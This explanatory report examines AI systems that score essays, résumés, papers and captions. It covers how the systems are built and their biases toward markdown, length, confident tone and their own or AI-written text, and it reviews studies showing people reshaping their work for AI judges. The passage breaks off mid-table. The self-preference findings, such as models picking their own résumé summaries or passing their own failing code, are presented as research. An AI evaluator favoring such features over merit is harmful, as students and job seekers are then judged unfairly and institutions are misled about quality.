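# How AI evaluators push human work toward what the model rewards

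## AI systems that judge human work, and the argument about their influence

An AI evaluator is a model that grades, ranks, scores or reviews people's work. Schools use evaluators to mark essays, employers use them to sort job applications, and scientific conferences have begun to use them to review papers. Each institution wants to measure something it cannot observe directly, such as writing skill, fitness for a job or scientific merit. In the debate about evaluators, "quality" means whatever the institution wants to measure. People who know that a model will judge their work may change it to suit the model, and critics fear that essays, applications and papers will grow more alike without getting better.

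Machine grading is much older than chatbots. Hua (2026), in *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment*, traces it to 1966, when Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade predicted essay grades from surface statistics such as word frequency and essay length. Its scores tracked those of human graders about as closely as two human graders track each other. Later programs added measures of grammar, mechanics and organization, and neural networks then learned patterns from the essays without a hand-made list of features. A teacher can now give a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, instructions in ordinary English and get a score.

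### Three ways to produce a score

Texas scores its state school tests, known as STAAR, with a model that learned from human grades. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), students first answer new questions in a field test, and people score the answers against a rubric, a written description of what each score requires. Educators choose "anchor" answers as examples of each score point. The scoring engine then trains on student answers and their human scores until it can imitate the scorers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the sample was 3,000 responses. The agency checks the engine on answers the engine has not processed before, and requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another.

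The engine also gives each score a confidence value. Answers with low confidence go to people, as do answers that look unlike the training material, such as those containing words that never occurred in it. This compensates for a weakness in the design, since a model that learned from past answers has little basis for scoring a new one that does not resemble them.

Such a scorer learns which measurable features go along with high human scores rather than what makes writing good. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026), which covers the company's online English test, acknowledges the difference, explaining that the features "act as clues to overall language ability". Duolingo trained its scorers on thousands of answers that examiners had marked, and reports about 85% agreement with humans, roughly the same as between two humans.

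A rubric-based evaluator does not go through this training. Its operator gives a general language model the rubric, the piece of work, and an instruction to act as a grader. The model returns a score and, on request, reasons or a full written review. The result depends heavily on how the model interprets rubric words such as "clear" or "well developed", since nobody has shown it what the institution's own graders mean by them. Some evaluators combine both approaches. Fortune (2025) reported that the model that scores application essays at Virginia Tech learned from past applicants' essays as well as the scoring rubric.

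A comparison-based evaluator gives no score at first. It gets two essays and picks the better one, then two more, and so on. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns the choices into a scale. It assigns every essay a strength, q, and sets the probability that essay A beats essay B at

q(A) / (q(A) + q(B)).

An essay of strength 3 should then beat an essay of strength 1 three times in four, and a computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the observed choices. *Pair2Score* (2026) describes the same procedure with human assessors, where it is called comparative judgment. Judging every pair takes a lot of work, because 1,000 essays make 499,500 pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) therefore favors a sparse selection of pairs, from which the method can still recover a common scale.

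AI graders often do better when they compare pieces of work than when they score each one alone. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance; a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment by Shibata and Miyamura in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.021 when it scored essays singly and 0.633 when it compared them. This is an extreme case with a weak model, and comparison doesn't always help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, includes a test on US exams in which a model that compared answers and also had the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric grading.

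### One essay through a rubric-based evaluator

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 22 language models evaluate argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10 against a rubric. Human raters had already given each essay a single score from 1 to 6. The median essay length was about 345 words.

The request to the model begins with instructions to act as an expert essay rater and score the essay as a whole, "using ONLY the rubric provided". The official rubric, which describes each of the six scores, comes next, followed by the student's text. The model must reply in a fixed format that software can store, giving a whole-number score from 1 to 6 and a one-sentence rationale. The request contains no sample essays and no information about the student or the rest of the class.

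The three models that agreed best with human raters each gave this essay a 3, while the human score was 5. Such gaps are common at the top of the scale because the models mostly give scores near the middle. Of the scores from the 18 downloadable models in the study, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, and essays that humans rated 6 averaged 4.00.

Rangel and Davalos then tried a correction. From 100 essays with human scores they fitted a formula that combines the three models' average score with the length of the essay in words:

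adjusted score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(length).

For the 610-word essay, this comes to about 3.7. Cut-points derived from the same 100 essays divide the scale into six bands, and 3.7 falls in the band for a 4, which runs from 3.43 to 4.08. The essay's final score is therefore one point above the models' score and one point below the human's.

The extra point came from length. Under this formula, an essay of 345 words with the same three 3s would stay at 3, and one of about 800 words would get a 5. A student who knew the formula could reach the human rater's grade by adding about 200 words of padding, provided the models still gave the essay a 3. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length this way for consequential decisions. They tested it because human scores rise with length much more steeply than the models' own scores do. Their data don't show whether the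 human raters rewarded length itself or fuller arguments that took more words.

On average, the correction raises agreement with human raters to 0.758, compared with 0.604 for the best downloadable model on its own and 0.745 between two humans. Testing programs usually ask for at least 0.70. Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model, reached 0.748 without correction, but it was tested on only 50 essays.

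### Where institutions use evaluators, and why

AI scoring is most established in school and language tests. In New Jersey, an automated system alone scored about 90% of student essays on the 2025 state tests, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. For the new tests in spring 2026, the contractor expected people to score about a quarter of the responses. Texas was still sending at least a quarter of answers to human scorers in September 2026, according to The Texas Tribune. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) explains that an AI engine scores the speaking and writing answers on the TOEFL, an English test that many foreign university applicants take. Duolingo's models score every answer on its English test. Most of these systems were trained on human grades. New Jersey officials stress that their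 system is not generative AI, so findings about chatbots that grade with a rubric may not apply to it.

University admissions offices are at an earlier stage. Virginia Tech used to have two people score each application essay; now one person and one AI model do it. If their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) emphasize that people make all the admission decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names the California Institute of Technology as another adopter. It is unclear how common the practice is, so in September 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, for information about it, according to *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026).

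The World Economic Forum puts the share of employers that screen or sort applicants with automated software at over 90%. This is the figure most often quoted for hiring, and Smith (2026) repeats it in *Q&A*, an interview with researchers who study hiring software. It is a poor measure of how widely AI evaluators are used, because an automated filter can be as simple as a rule that applicants need a college degree. Also, not all AI hiring tools judge written work. The vendor the researchers studied, one of a limited number that supply many employers, scores how applicants play short computer games.

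More than half of researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI tools while reviewing scientific papers, which can mean anything from polishing a sentence to letting the AI judge the paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites that survey and describes an official trial in which the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human reviews.

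The most obvious reason to use AI to judge human work is cost. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures each, then had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption. The model's grades cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents per caption, and took a day of programming. The students' grades cost $6,480, or about $1.56 per caption, and took each student an average of 54 hours. For essays, Rangel and Davalos put the price of AI grading at between $0.12 and $7.20 per thousand, depending on the model.

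Texas turned to machine scoring after a redesign of its tests multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven. The Texas Tribune reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The Austin Chronicle reported a cut of almost 10,000 scorers from about 15,000, and a net saving of about $9.8 million. The two papers' headcounts conflict, but both show a steep fall.

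Speed matters most where volume is rising. Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025 and presents its AI reader as a way to send decisions earlier without raising the application fee. The university also expects more consistent scoring, and Duolingo makes the same argument, noting that human raters get tired. An institution can freeze a model so that the same model scores every essay, although Hua notes that language models' scores can shift with the wording of the prompt or between repeated runs. A tired rater's errors are scattered, so students can't plan for them, but if a frozen model overrates some feature, it does so for everyone, which gives test-takers a fixed target to learn.

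### The argument in five premises

Julie Borst of the advocacy group Save Our Schools New Jersey voiced part of the worry in a story carried by Government Technology. She feared that students with unusual writing styles might get lower scores because the system looks for particular words and phrases or a standard number of sentences.

1. Evaluators reward features other than quality. They have stable tendencies to score some features higher than the contribution of those features to quality warrants. Such a tendency is an evaluator preference, a term that implies no desire in the model.
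2. People adapt. They change their work to suit what they think the evaluator rewards.
3. Much of this adaptation is gaming, which raises the score without raising quality. The alternative is improvement, which raises the score by raising quality.
4. The adaptation makes people's work more alike. This fall in variety across a population is narrowing, or homogenization.
5. Narrowing is a loss.

Conclusion: institutions should build and use evaluators differently.

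Premises 2 and 4 are empirical. An experimenter can tell some writers that a model will judge their work and others that a person will, then compare what they write. Variety is harder to measure than length, but it can be measured. Premises 1 and 3 are also empirical, but testing them requires a judgment, because nobody can show that a score exceeds quality without first deciding what quality is. For example, whether adding 200 words to the 610-word essay would be gaming depends on what the words contribute, and competent readers may disagree about that. Premise 5 is evaluative. Two people could accept every measurement and still disagree about it, because one regrets the lost voices and the other is pleased that lab reports have become easier to read.

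Some of the premises can hold without the others. People act on what they believe about an evaluator, so premise 2 could be true of a model with no preferences. Work can also become more alike because it improves, as it would if every student learned to support claims with evidence. People who game the evaluator may still produce different work if they guess differently about what the model rewards. Many people also now write with a writing assistant, an AI model that suggests or drafts text. When essays grow more alike, the main cause may be the assistant rather than the evaluator.

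The conclusion depends on a comparison between AI and human graders, which the five premises leave out. Human graders also have preferences, and students were writing to please their teachers long before machines marked essays. Defenders of the argument can reply that several thousand temporary scorers do not all share the same tastes, while a single model may score every essay in a state. They also have to show that a better arrangement is affordable. In Texas, human scoring of the redesigned tests would have cost up to $20 million more a year, according to The Austin Chronicle.

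## What an evaluator rewards besides quality

The first premise of the argument is that evaluators reward features other than quality. A simple equation makes it precise:

score = quality + preference + random error.

Quality is the score the work deserves by the institution's standard. Random error is the part of the score that changes when the same model scores the same work again, and it averages to zero over many scorings. Preference is the stable amount by which the evaluator over-rewards or under-rewards features of the work. If clear headings make an essay half a point better and the evaluator gives a full point for them, half of that point is quality and the other half is preference.

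Averaging a model's repeated scores reduces random error but not the model's preferences. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, had four models score each of 210 résumés 20 times because a model's answer can vary between calls, even at the setting meant to make it most repeatable.

Some stable errors are not preferences. A lenient evaluator adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Rangel and Davalos found scores bunched near the middle. This bunching lowers the scores of strong essays, whatever their style.

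Bias against a social group depends on who the author is or seems to be, whereas an evaluator preference depends on features that any author could adopt. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found both in the same models. The models struggled to treat equally qualified résumés as equal, and some favored Black and women candidates in certain occupations, such as software engineering. The two can overlap because groups differ in how they write. An evaluator that marks down cautious phrasing will also mark down people from cultures or professions where caution is considered polite.

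When a rubric explicitly gives points for a feature, such as topic sentences, that feature is part of quality as the school has defined it, and any objection to rewarding it is an objection to the rubric. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a Korean writing rubric under which essays by language models scored higher than essays by students. The rubric alone could produce such a result, without any preference in the evaluator.

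### Holding the content fixed

Since researchers cannot observe quality directly, they cancel it out. They take one piece of work, make a second version that differs only in form, and have the evaluator score both many times. If the two versions are equally good, then

average score of A − average score of B = preference for A's form over B's.

The second version must be a merit-preserving edit, meaning a change that competent human judges think leaves the quality of the work the same. For example, *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested whether models favor job candidates who trust AI by rewriting the self-introductions in 566 real résumés and leaving the qualifications alone. The study also had the skeptical candidates talk about verification and human oversight, because a hostile tone by itself might have lowered their scores.

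Another design gives the suspect feature to the worse answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) introduces tests in which some pairs combine a wrong answer in assertive language with a right answer in tentative language, and others combine a wrong answer in professional formatting with a right answer in plain text. If an evaluator picks the wrong answer, its choice can't be defended on the grounds that the style made the answer better. But the evaluator may have been unable to identify the right answer in any style, so its choice shows a preference for the style only if it does better when the style is neutral.

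Formatting produces some of the largest effects. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The content was identical, so the right verdict was always a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown, so 0 means no preference and 1 means markdown always wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

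Only some models favor longer answers. When Soumik padded answers to almost three times their length, Llama and both Gemini models favored the padded version, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the short one. All five usually recognized when a shorter answer was incomplete. Soumik also found almost no tendency to favor whichever answer came first, a well-known fault of earlier models.

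A confident tone helps more consistently. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave models confident and hedged versions of interview answers with the same technical content. One model, Llama 70B, rated 7 of 11 confident answers as showing at least basic understanding, and 5 of them as showing exceptional or deep competence. It found clear understanding in none of the hedged answers. The sample is tiny, but larger tests have found similar effects. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including those for length and assertiveness, and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several of them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews work showing that models penalize expressions of uncertainty, and that appeals to authority raise scores even when the prompt warns against them.

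How much an answer's assertiveness affects an evaluator's judgment depends on the prompting procedure as well as the model. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline procedure, but by at most 2 points when the same models were prompted another way.

Most of these experiments use short answers to questions, and AI often wrote the answers. An essay or a job application gives an evaluator much more information. The most detailed evidence on human work is about résumés.

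### Résumés: the evaluator against the human writer

Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to give higher scores to text written by itself or a similar model. It matters in hiring because many applicants now polish their résumés with a chatbot, and employers may screen those résumés with the same one. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, tests what happens when applicants and employers use the same model.

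Xu and colleagues began with 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. Each opened with an executive summary, a short paragraph describing the applicant. They removed it and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They then gave the same model the two summaries in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and had it answer "A" or "B" for the stronger candidate. Both summaries described the same person, so neither candidate was stronger.

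The test covered nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama. Eight of them favored their own summaries. The raw gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human's ranged from 26 to 98 percentage points.

A model may simply write better summaries than a job seeker does, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality in two ways. The first was a statistical model of each choice. It included measures of length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and pronoun use, along with two measures of how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. A coefficient, β, captured whatever advantage remained for the evaluator's own text. They converted it into a gap between two probabilities:

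self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1).

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which corresponds to a self-preference of 82%. With the measured features equal, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human's about 9%. Self-preference was between 67% and 82% for all the larger models, 28% for Mistral-7B, and about 12% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, while the smallest Llama showed none.

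As a second control, Xu and colleagues recruited 18 annotators, who did not know where the summaries came from. Three annotators judged each type of comparison, with 30 pairs apiece. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the large Llama consistently chose their own summaries even when the annotators thought the human-written ones were better.

The main design has a weakness because the models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, while the human summaries often left out most of it. One applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's summary for the same person lists a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. An evaluator that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer the second, and measures of tone and vocabulary do not fully capture the difference.

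In a follow-up experiment that addresses much of this, Xu and colleagues told the models to revise the human summary without adding or removing information, as an applicant might before submitting it. By the same formula, GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 82% to about 49%, and the large Llama model's from 79% to about 69%. Part of the original effect was therefore probably a response to fuller information, at least for GPT-4o, but a large preference remained when only the wording had changed.

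To see how this could affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. In each round, five candidates appeared twice, once with the human summary and once with the evaluator's, and the model picked four of the ten entries for interview. Candidates with the evaluator's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with human summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobile work.

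These figures are probably an upper limit for real hiring. The simulation compares versions that describe the same people and differ only in wording, whereas real applicants also differ in experience, and employers see more than the summary. The models are also old, and Xu and colleagues more than halved the effect with simple remedies. But newer work reports similar effects. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the edits that most destabilize a model's verdict on an unchanged candidate. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also finds an advantage that does not depend on the candidate's quality.

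The results differ when both summaries come from AI. DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own, by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over the large Llama's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. After Xu and colleagues controlled for quality using the annotators' judgments, none of these preferences was statistically significant. Whether an applicant uses a chatbot at all therefore seems to matter much more than whether it is the one the employer uses.

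### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found a similar bias outside hiring. They collected human-written texts about 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write competing versions. For each product, the model got a list of features GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For each paper, it got the full text without the abstract and was told to match the original abstract's length. For each film, it got only the title and year.

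The evaluator then had to recommend one of the two products, include one of the two papers in a literature review, or pick one of the two films to buy. It saw every pair twice, once in each order, because some models strongly favored the first option. GPT-4, for example, chose the first film 73% of the time.

Laurito and colleagues also showed texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human research assistants, who did not know which versions came from AI. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI version.

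| Item | AI writer | Human choices | Model choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For products, people preferred the human text, while the models preferred the AI text. For papers and films, people often liked the AI version too, but the models usually liked it more than people did.

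The human evidence in this comparison is limited, with only 13 assistants in total and six for each kind of item. The assistants could also answer that they had no preference, while the models had to choose. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the raw counts for products and papers. Its human percentages include the "no preference" answers in the total, which understates people's preference for AI text. Without those answers, the human share for GPT-4's abstracts rises from 60% to 65%, which narrows the gap with the models, but the share for GPT-4's product descriptions rises only from 28% to 30%. The earlier version called the evidence of bias clear for products and inconclusive for papers, and that still seems right.

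Laurito and colleagues suggest that some of the effect may instead be ordinary social bias. Human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's class, nationality or first language, and AI prose mostly lacks them. An evaluator that penalizes those signs would favor AI text even without a preference for AI text as such. Their data cannot distinguish this bias from such a preference.

### Why models favor model-written text

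One proposed cause is self-recognition. A model may rate its own text higher because it can tell it from other text. The main evidence comes from a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarizes. Models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more, and further training strengthened both tendencies together.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tests this more directly. Telling a model that it, or another model, had produced a piece of work changed the score even though the work was identical. But real essays and résumés carry no such label, so the model would have to infer authorship from the text, and its guesses may not be true recognition. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) lists an experiment in which judgments of quality dominated recognition. If a model tends to claim whichever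 text looks better as its own, recognition and preference will rise together without one causing the other.

The other main candidate is predictability. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Perplexity summarizes how surprising it finds a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | earlier words) ).

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites evidence that evaluators give higher ratings to low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 10 equally likely words. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model. Related models learn from similar data, so each one's writing also has low perplexity for the others.

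This explanation fits the résumé and product results better than self-recognition does, because it accounts for a general preference for AI prose. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed data from Laurito and colleagues and found no detectable preference for a model's own text over text from other models. *Self- and Other-Labels* objects that predictability cannot explain why a label changes the score of an identical text. That is correct, but labels and predictability could both affect scores. The same paper found no self-preference after controls in an experiment where models judged selections they had made, but the design had removed their characteristic prose style. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether predictable prose gets higher scores.

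Some of what researchers have called self-preference is probably random error. Suppose that a model gets a hard math problem wrong, and then has to choose between its own answer and another model's correct one. If it has no idea which is right, it will pick its own about half the time, and a researcher who counts wrong votes will record a bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this. They replaced the evaluator's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same problem from a third model, then measured

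P(evaluator picks its own wrong answer) − P(evaluator picks the third model's wrong answer).

Over 37,448 comparisons, the correction removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. On a set of math problems, Llama 3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, and the difference after the correction was −5.1%. A real effect remained for some models, especially larger ones. For Qwen 2.5-72B on the same problems, the figure fell from 54.1% to 20.0%.

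This result is strong evidence against the idea that evaluators favor their own output. It is much weaker evidence against a preference for AI text over human text, because the replacement answer also came from an AI model. Any general preference for AI prose would affect both terms of the subtraction and cancel out.

Newer models do still favor themselves on some tasks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passes a test. They compared how often an evaluator passed its own failing work with how often it passed failing work by unrelated models. On code, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right. A more likely reason than taste in prose is that a model that misunderstood a programming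 problem when writing the code misunderstands it again when checking it. On a second set of objective criteria, only two of the twelve evaluators had a statistically significant self-preference.

For people who submit their own work, the important finding is that AI evaluators share a preference for AI prose. Some evidence suggests that self-recognition is a cause, and predictability explains more of the pattern, but no experiment has changed only the predictability of human essays or résumés and measured the effect on their scores.

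### Whose preference it is

An AI evaluator produces the scores, but the people who can be held responsible for its preferences are those who shaped its training. Developers first train a language model to predict text. In a second stage, called post-training, they train it further on example answers and on ratings of its answers, many of which come from people. If the raters liked confident answers with bullet points, the model may learn to write that way and to give such answers higher scores.

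Some evidence suggests that post-training matters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies post-training data as one influence on a model's self-preference. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares models before and after post-training and treats the recognizable AI style as a product of it. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that styles of persuasion learned in post-training explain some of the self-preference that remained after their correction.

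Still, the raters' preferences probably don't fully explain the models' preferences. Soumik's annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while some of the models chose it on nearly every pair. Two annotators don't represent the raters who trained those models well, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training can turn a mild human preference into a nearly absolute one. The differences between companies' models suggest that developers' choices also play a part. In Soumik's results for length, the models ranged from Llama, which clearly favored padding, to Claude, which slightly disfavored it.

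Where an evaluator's preferences come from affects what a school or employer can fix. A school that grades essays with a general chatbot inherits preferences from a company that trained the model mainly to answer questions. A state that trains a scorer on its own graders' marks, as Texas does, is more likely to inherit their preferences. In both cases the institution also has some influence through its instructions, as the effect of prompting on confident answers shows.

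### Is the favored text simply better?

The main objection is that AI prose is often good. If a chatbot makes a résumé clearer, a sensible person would reward it too. Yu and colleagues put a version of this objection to Laurito's team, suggesting that models may just use effective ways of communicating. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (2025) that they count as bias only the amount by which models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. By that standard, the reward for GPT-4's abstracts is mostly legitimate, but the reward for its product descriptions is not.

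Another human comparison partly supports the objection. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had readers compare scientific texts with versions that a model had improved. Readers tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they chose the original in a substantial share of cases. An evaluator that gave some credit for such improvements would agree with readers.

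With fiction, models favor AI writing more than people do. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a language model rate human and AI stories on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. The people rated the AI stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, and about the same as the human stories on the other nine dimensions. The model strongly and systematically preferred the AI stories, and its scores differed significantly from the people's scores on all 11 dimensions.

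The choice of human judges also matters. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare passages by expert writers and AI. When the AI worked from ordinary prompts, the trained readers favored the human writing for its quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the other readers favored the AI writing by odds of about 1.8 to one. An evaluator that chose the AI passages would be recognizing quality if the other readers set the standard, but showing a separate preference if the trained readers did.

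Under the equation, the institution makes that decision, so the objection is much stronger in some settings than in others. A writing test is supposed to measure the writing. If competent readers find an essay clearer after revision, it is better and should get a higher score, although the school may still care who revised it. An employer hiring an accountant wants to know who will be good at accounting. The two summaries in each of Xu and colleagues' pairs described the same person, who would do the job equally well whichever one the employer read. Unless the job involves a lot of writing, a reward for the more polished summary counts as preference, even when that summary is better written.

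## How people change their work when a model will judge it

The second premise is that people adapt to the evaluator. A student who runs several drafts through a grading program can learn from the scores what the program rewards, but a job applicant who sends one résumé and hears nothing back has to guess.

The student can adapt to the program's preferences only if the program has some, so this kind of adaptation requires premise 1 to be true. If the program scored only quality, a student who kept every change that raised the score would end up with a better essay, give or take some random error. The applicant's guesswork doesn't require premise 1, because someone who believes that AI favors numbers will fill a résumé with them even if the employer has no evaluator.

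Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, surveyed 1,421 people who had applied for jobs through Equalture, a company that tests applicants with games. The company had not told them who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.69, although the company's software does not use AI, according to Klesse's employer, Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Applicants who suspected more involvement by an algorithm said they had adjusted their behavior more, but the correlation was weak (0.12), and a survey cannot show that the suspicion caused the adjustment. Anxious applicants, for example, might be more likely both to suspect an algorithm and to adjust their behavior.

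### Describing oneself to an algorithm

Goergen and colleagues ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total to test cause and effect. They expected people to believe that AI values analytical thinking over intuition, and therefore to describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half read that a person would. They then rated their agreement with statements about themselves from 1 to 7. The AI group agreed more with analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", averaging 6.00 compared with 5.59 in the other group. They agreed less with intuitive statements, such as "I would go by what felt good to me", averaging 4.20 compared with 4.82.

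People also present themselves differently to human assessors. In a larger experiment, participants who described themselves without any mention of an assessment had an average analytical rating of 5.42. The average was 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI, so expecting an AI raised the average more than twice as much as expecting a human did.

These ratings were easy to change and had no consequences. In a more realistic test, 1,789 online workers applied to join a real pool of research participants by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least like them. Goergen and colleagues added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. The sum is 10 if all four come first, 26 if they all come last, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median was 18 when a "qualified person" would assess the ranking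 and 16 when a "qualified algorithm" would. The researchers also advertised a real job for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork. Among the 278 applicants, those describing themselves to an AI claimed to be slightly more analytical than those describing themselves to a recruiter. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on Upwork.

The effects are small to moderate. In a sample chosen to represent the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, the AI group gave more analytical self-descriptions than the human group, by 0.30 standard deviations. This means that a random person from the AI group gives a more analytical self-description than a random person from the human group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

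Participants said that the AI gave more weight to analytical qualities than a human assessor would. But people may report such a belief without acting on it, so Goergen and colleagues tested whether changing the belief changed the behavior. They repeated the ranking task with 2,321 people and asked one group to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. The median sum was 18 for people assessed by the algorithm, 20 for those assessed by a person, and 20 for those assessed by the algorithm after reconsidering their expectations. In another version, people wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They then described themselves as slightly less analytical than people who faced a human assessor did.

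The second version practically tells people which attributes to emphasize. The first is more convincing because its instructions never mention analysis or intuition, but 196 people in its reconsidering group quit, compared with fewer than 30 in each of the other groups. Most left when they reached the writing exercise, and those who stayed may have been more willing to follow a hint. Even so, the two experiments together are good evidence that the belief drives much of the behavior.

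Goergen and colleagues did not test whether any real evaluator rewards analytical self-descriptions. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) notes that believing AI rewards them affects applicants "regardless of whether this is actually the case". The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, an article on the same research for managers, describes blogs and videos in which applicants trade theories about what AI rewards. Few employers publish information that would correct a wrong theory.

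A wrong belief could still affect who gets a job. Some participants described themselves once for an AI and once for a human, at least four days apart. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that accepts only people whose average analytical rating is above 6 out of 7. Under that rule, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

The 27% shows that a modest average shift can change many individual outcomes near a cut-off, but it is not an estimate of how many real hiring decisions change. No sensible employer would hire on a single self-rating. The figure also counts only people who pass with the AI and fail with the human, not the reverse. And people's answers vary from one day to the next, so some would cross a cut-off of 6 even if the assessor stayed the same.

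Many employers use AI for the first stages and leave the final decision to a person. When Goergen and colleagues described that arrangement to participants, the median sum was 19, compared with 18 for the algorithm alone and 20 for the person alone. Telling applicants that a person makes the final decision seems to reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

### Writing captions for ChatGPT

People can change how they describe themselves with little effort. In their caption experiment, Almog and colleagues tested whether an AI judge also changes how people do a piece of work. They told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Each caption had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and the graders looked for interesting, effortful and accurate captions. Each caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar.

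Since both kinds of grader scored every caption, their grades, out of 9, can be compared across the two groups.

| Average per caption | Writer expected a human | Writer expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
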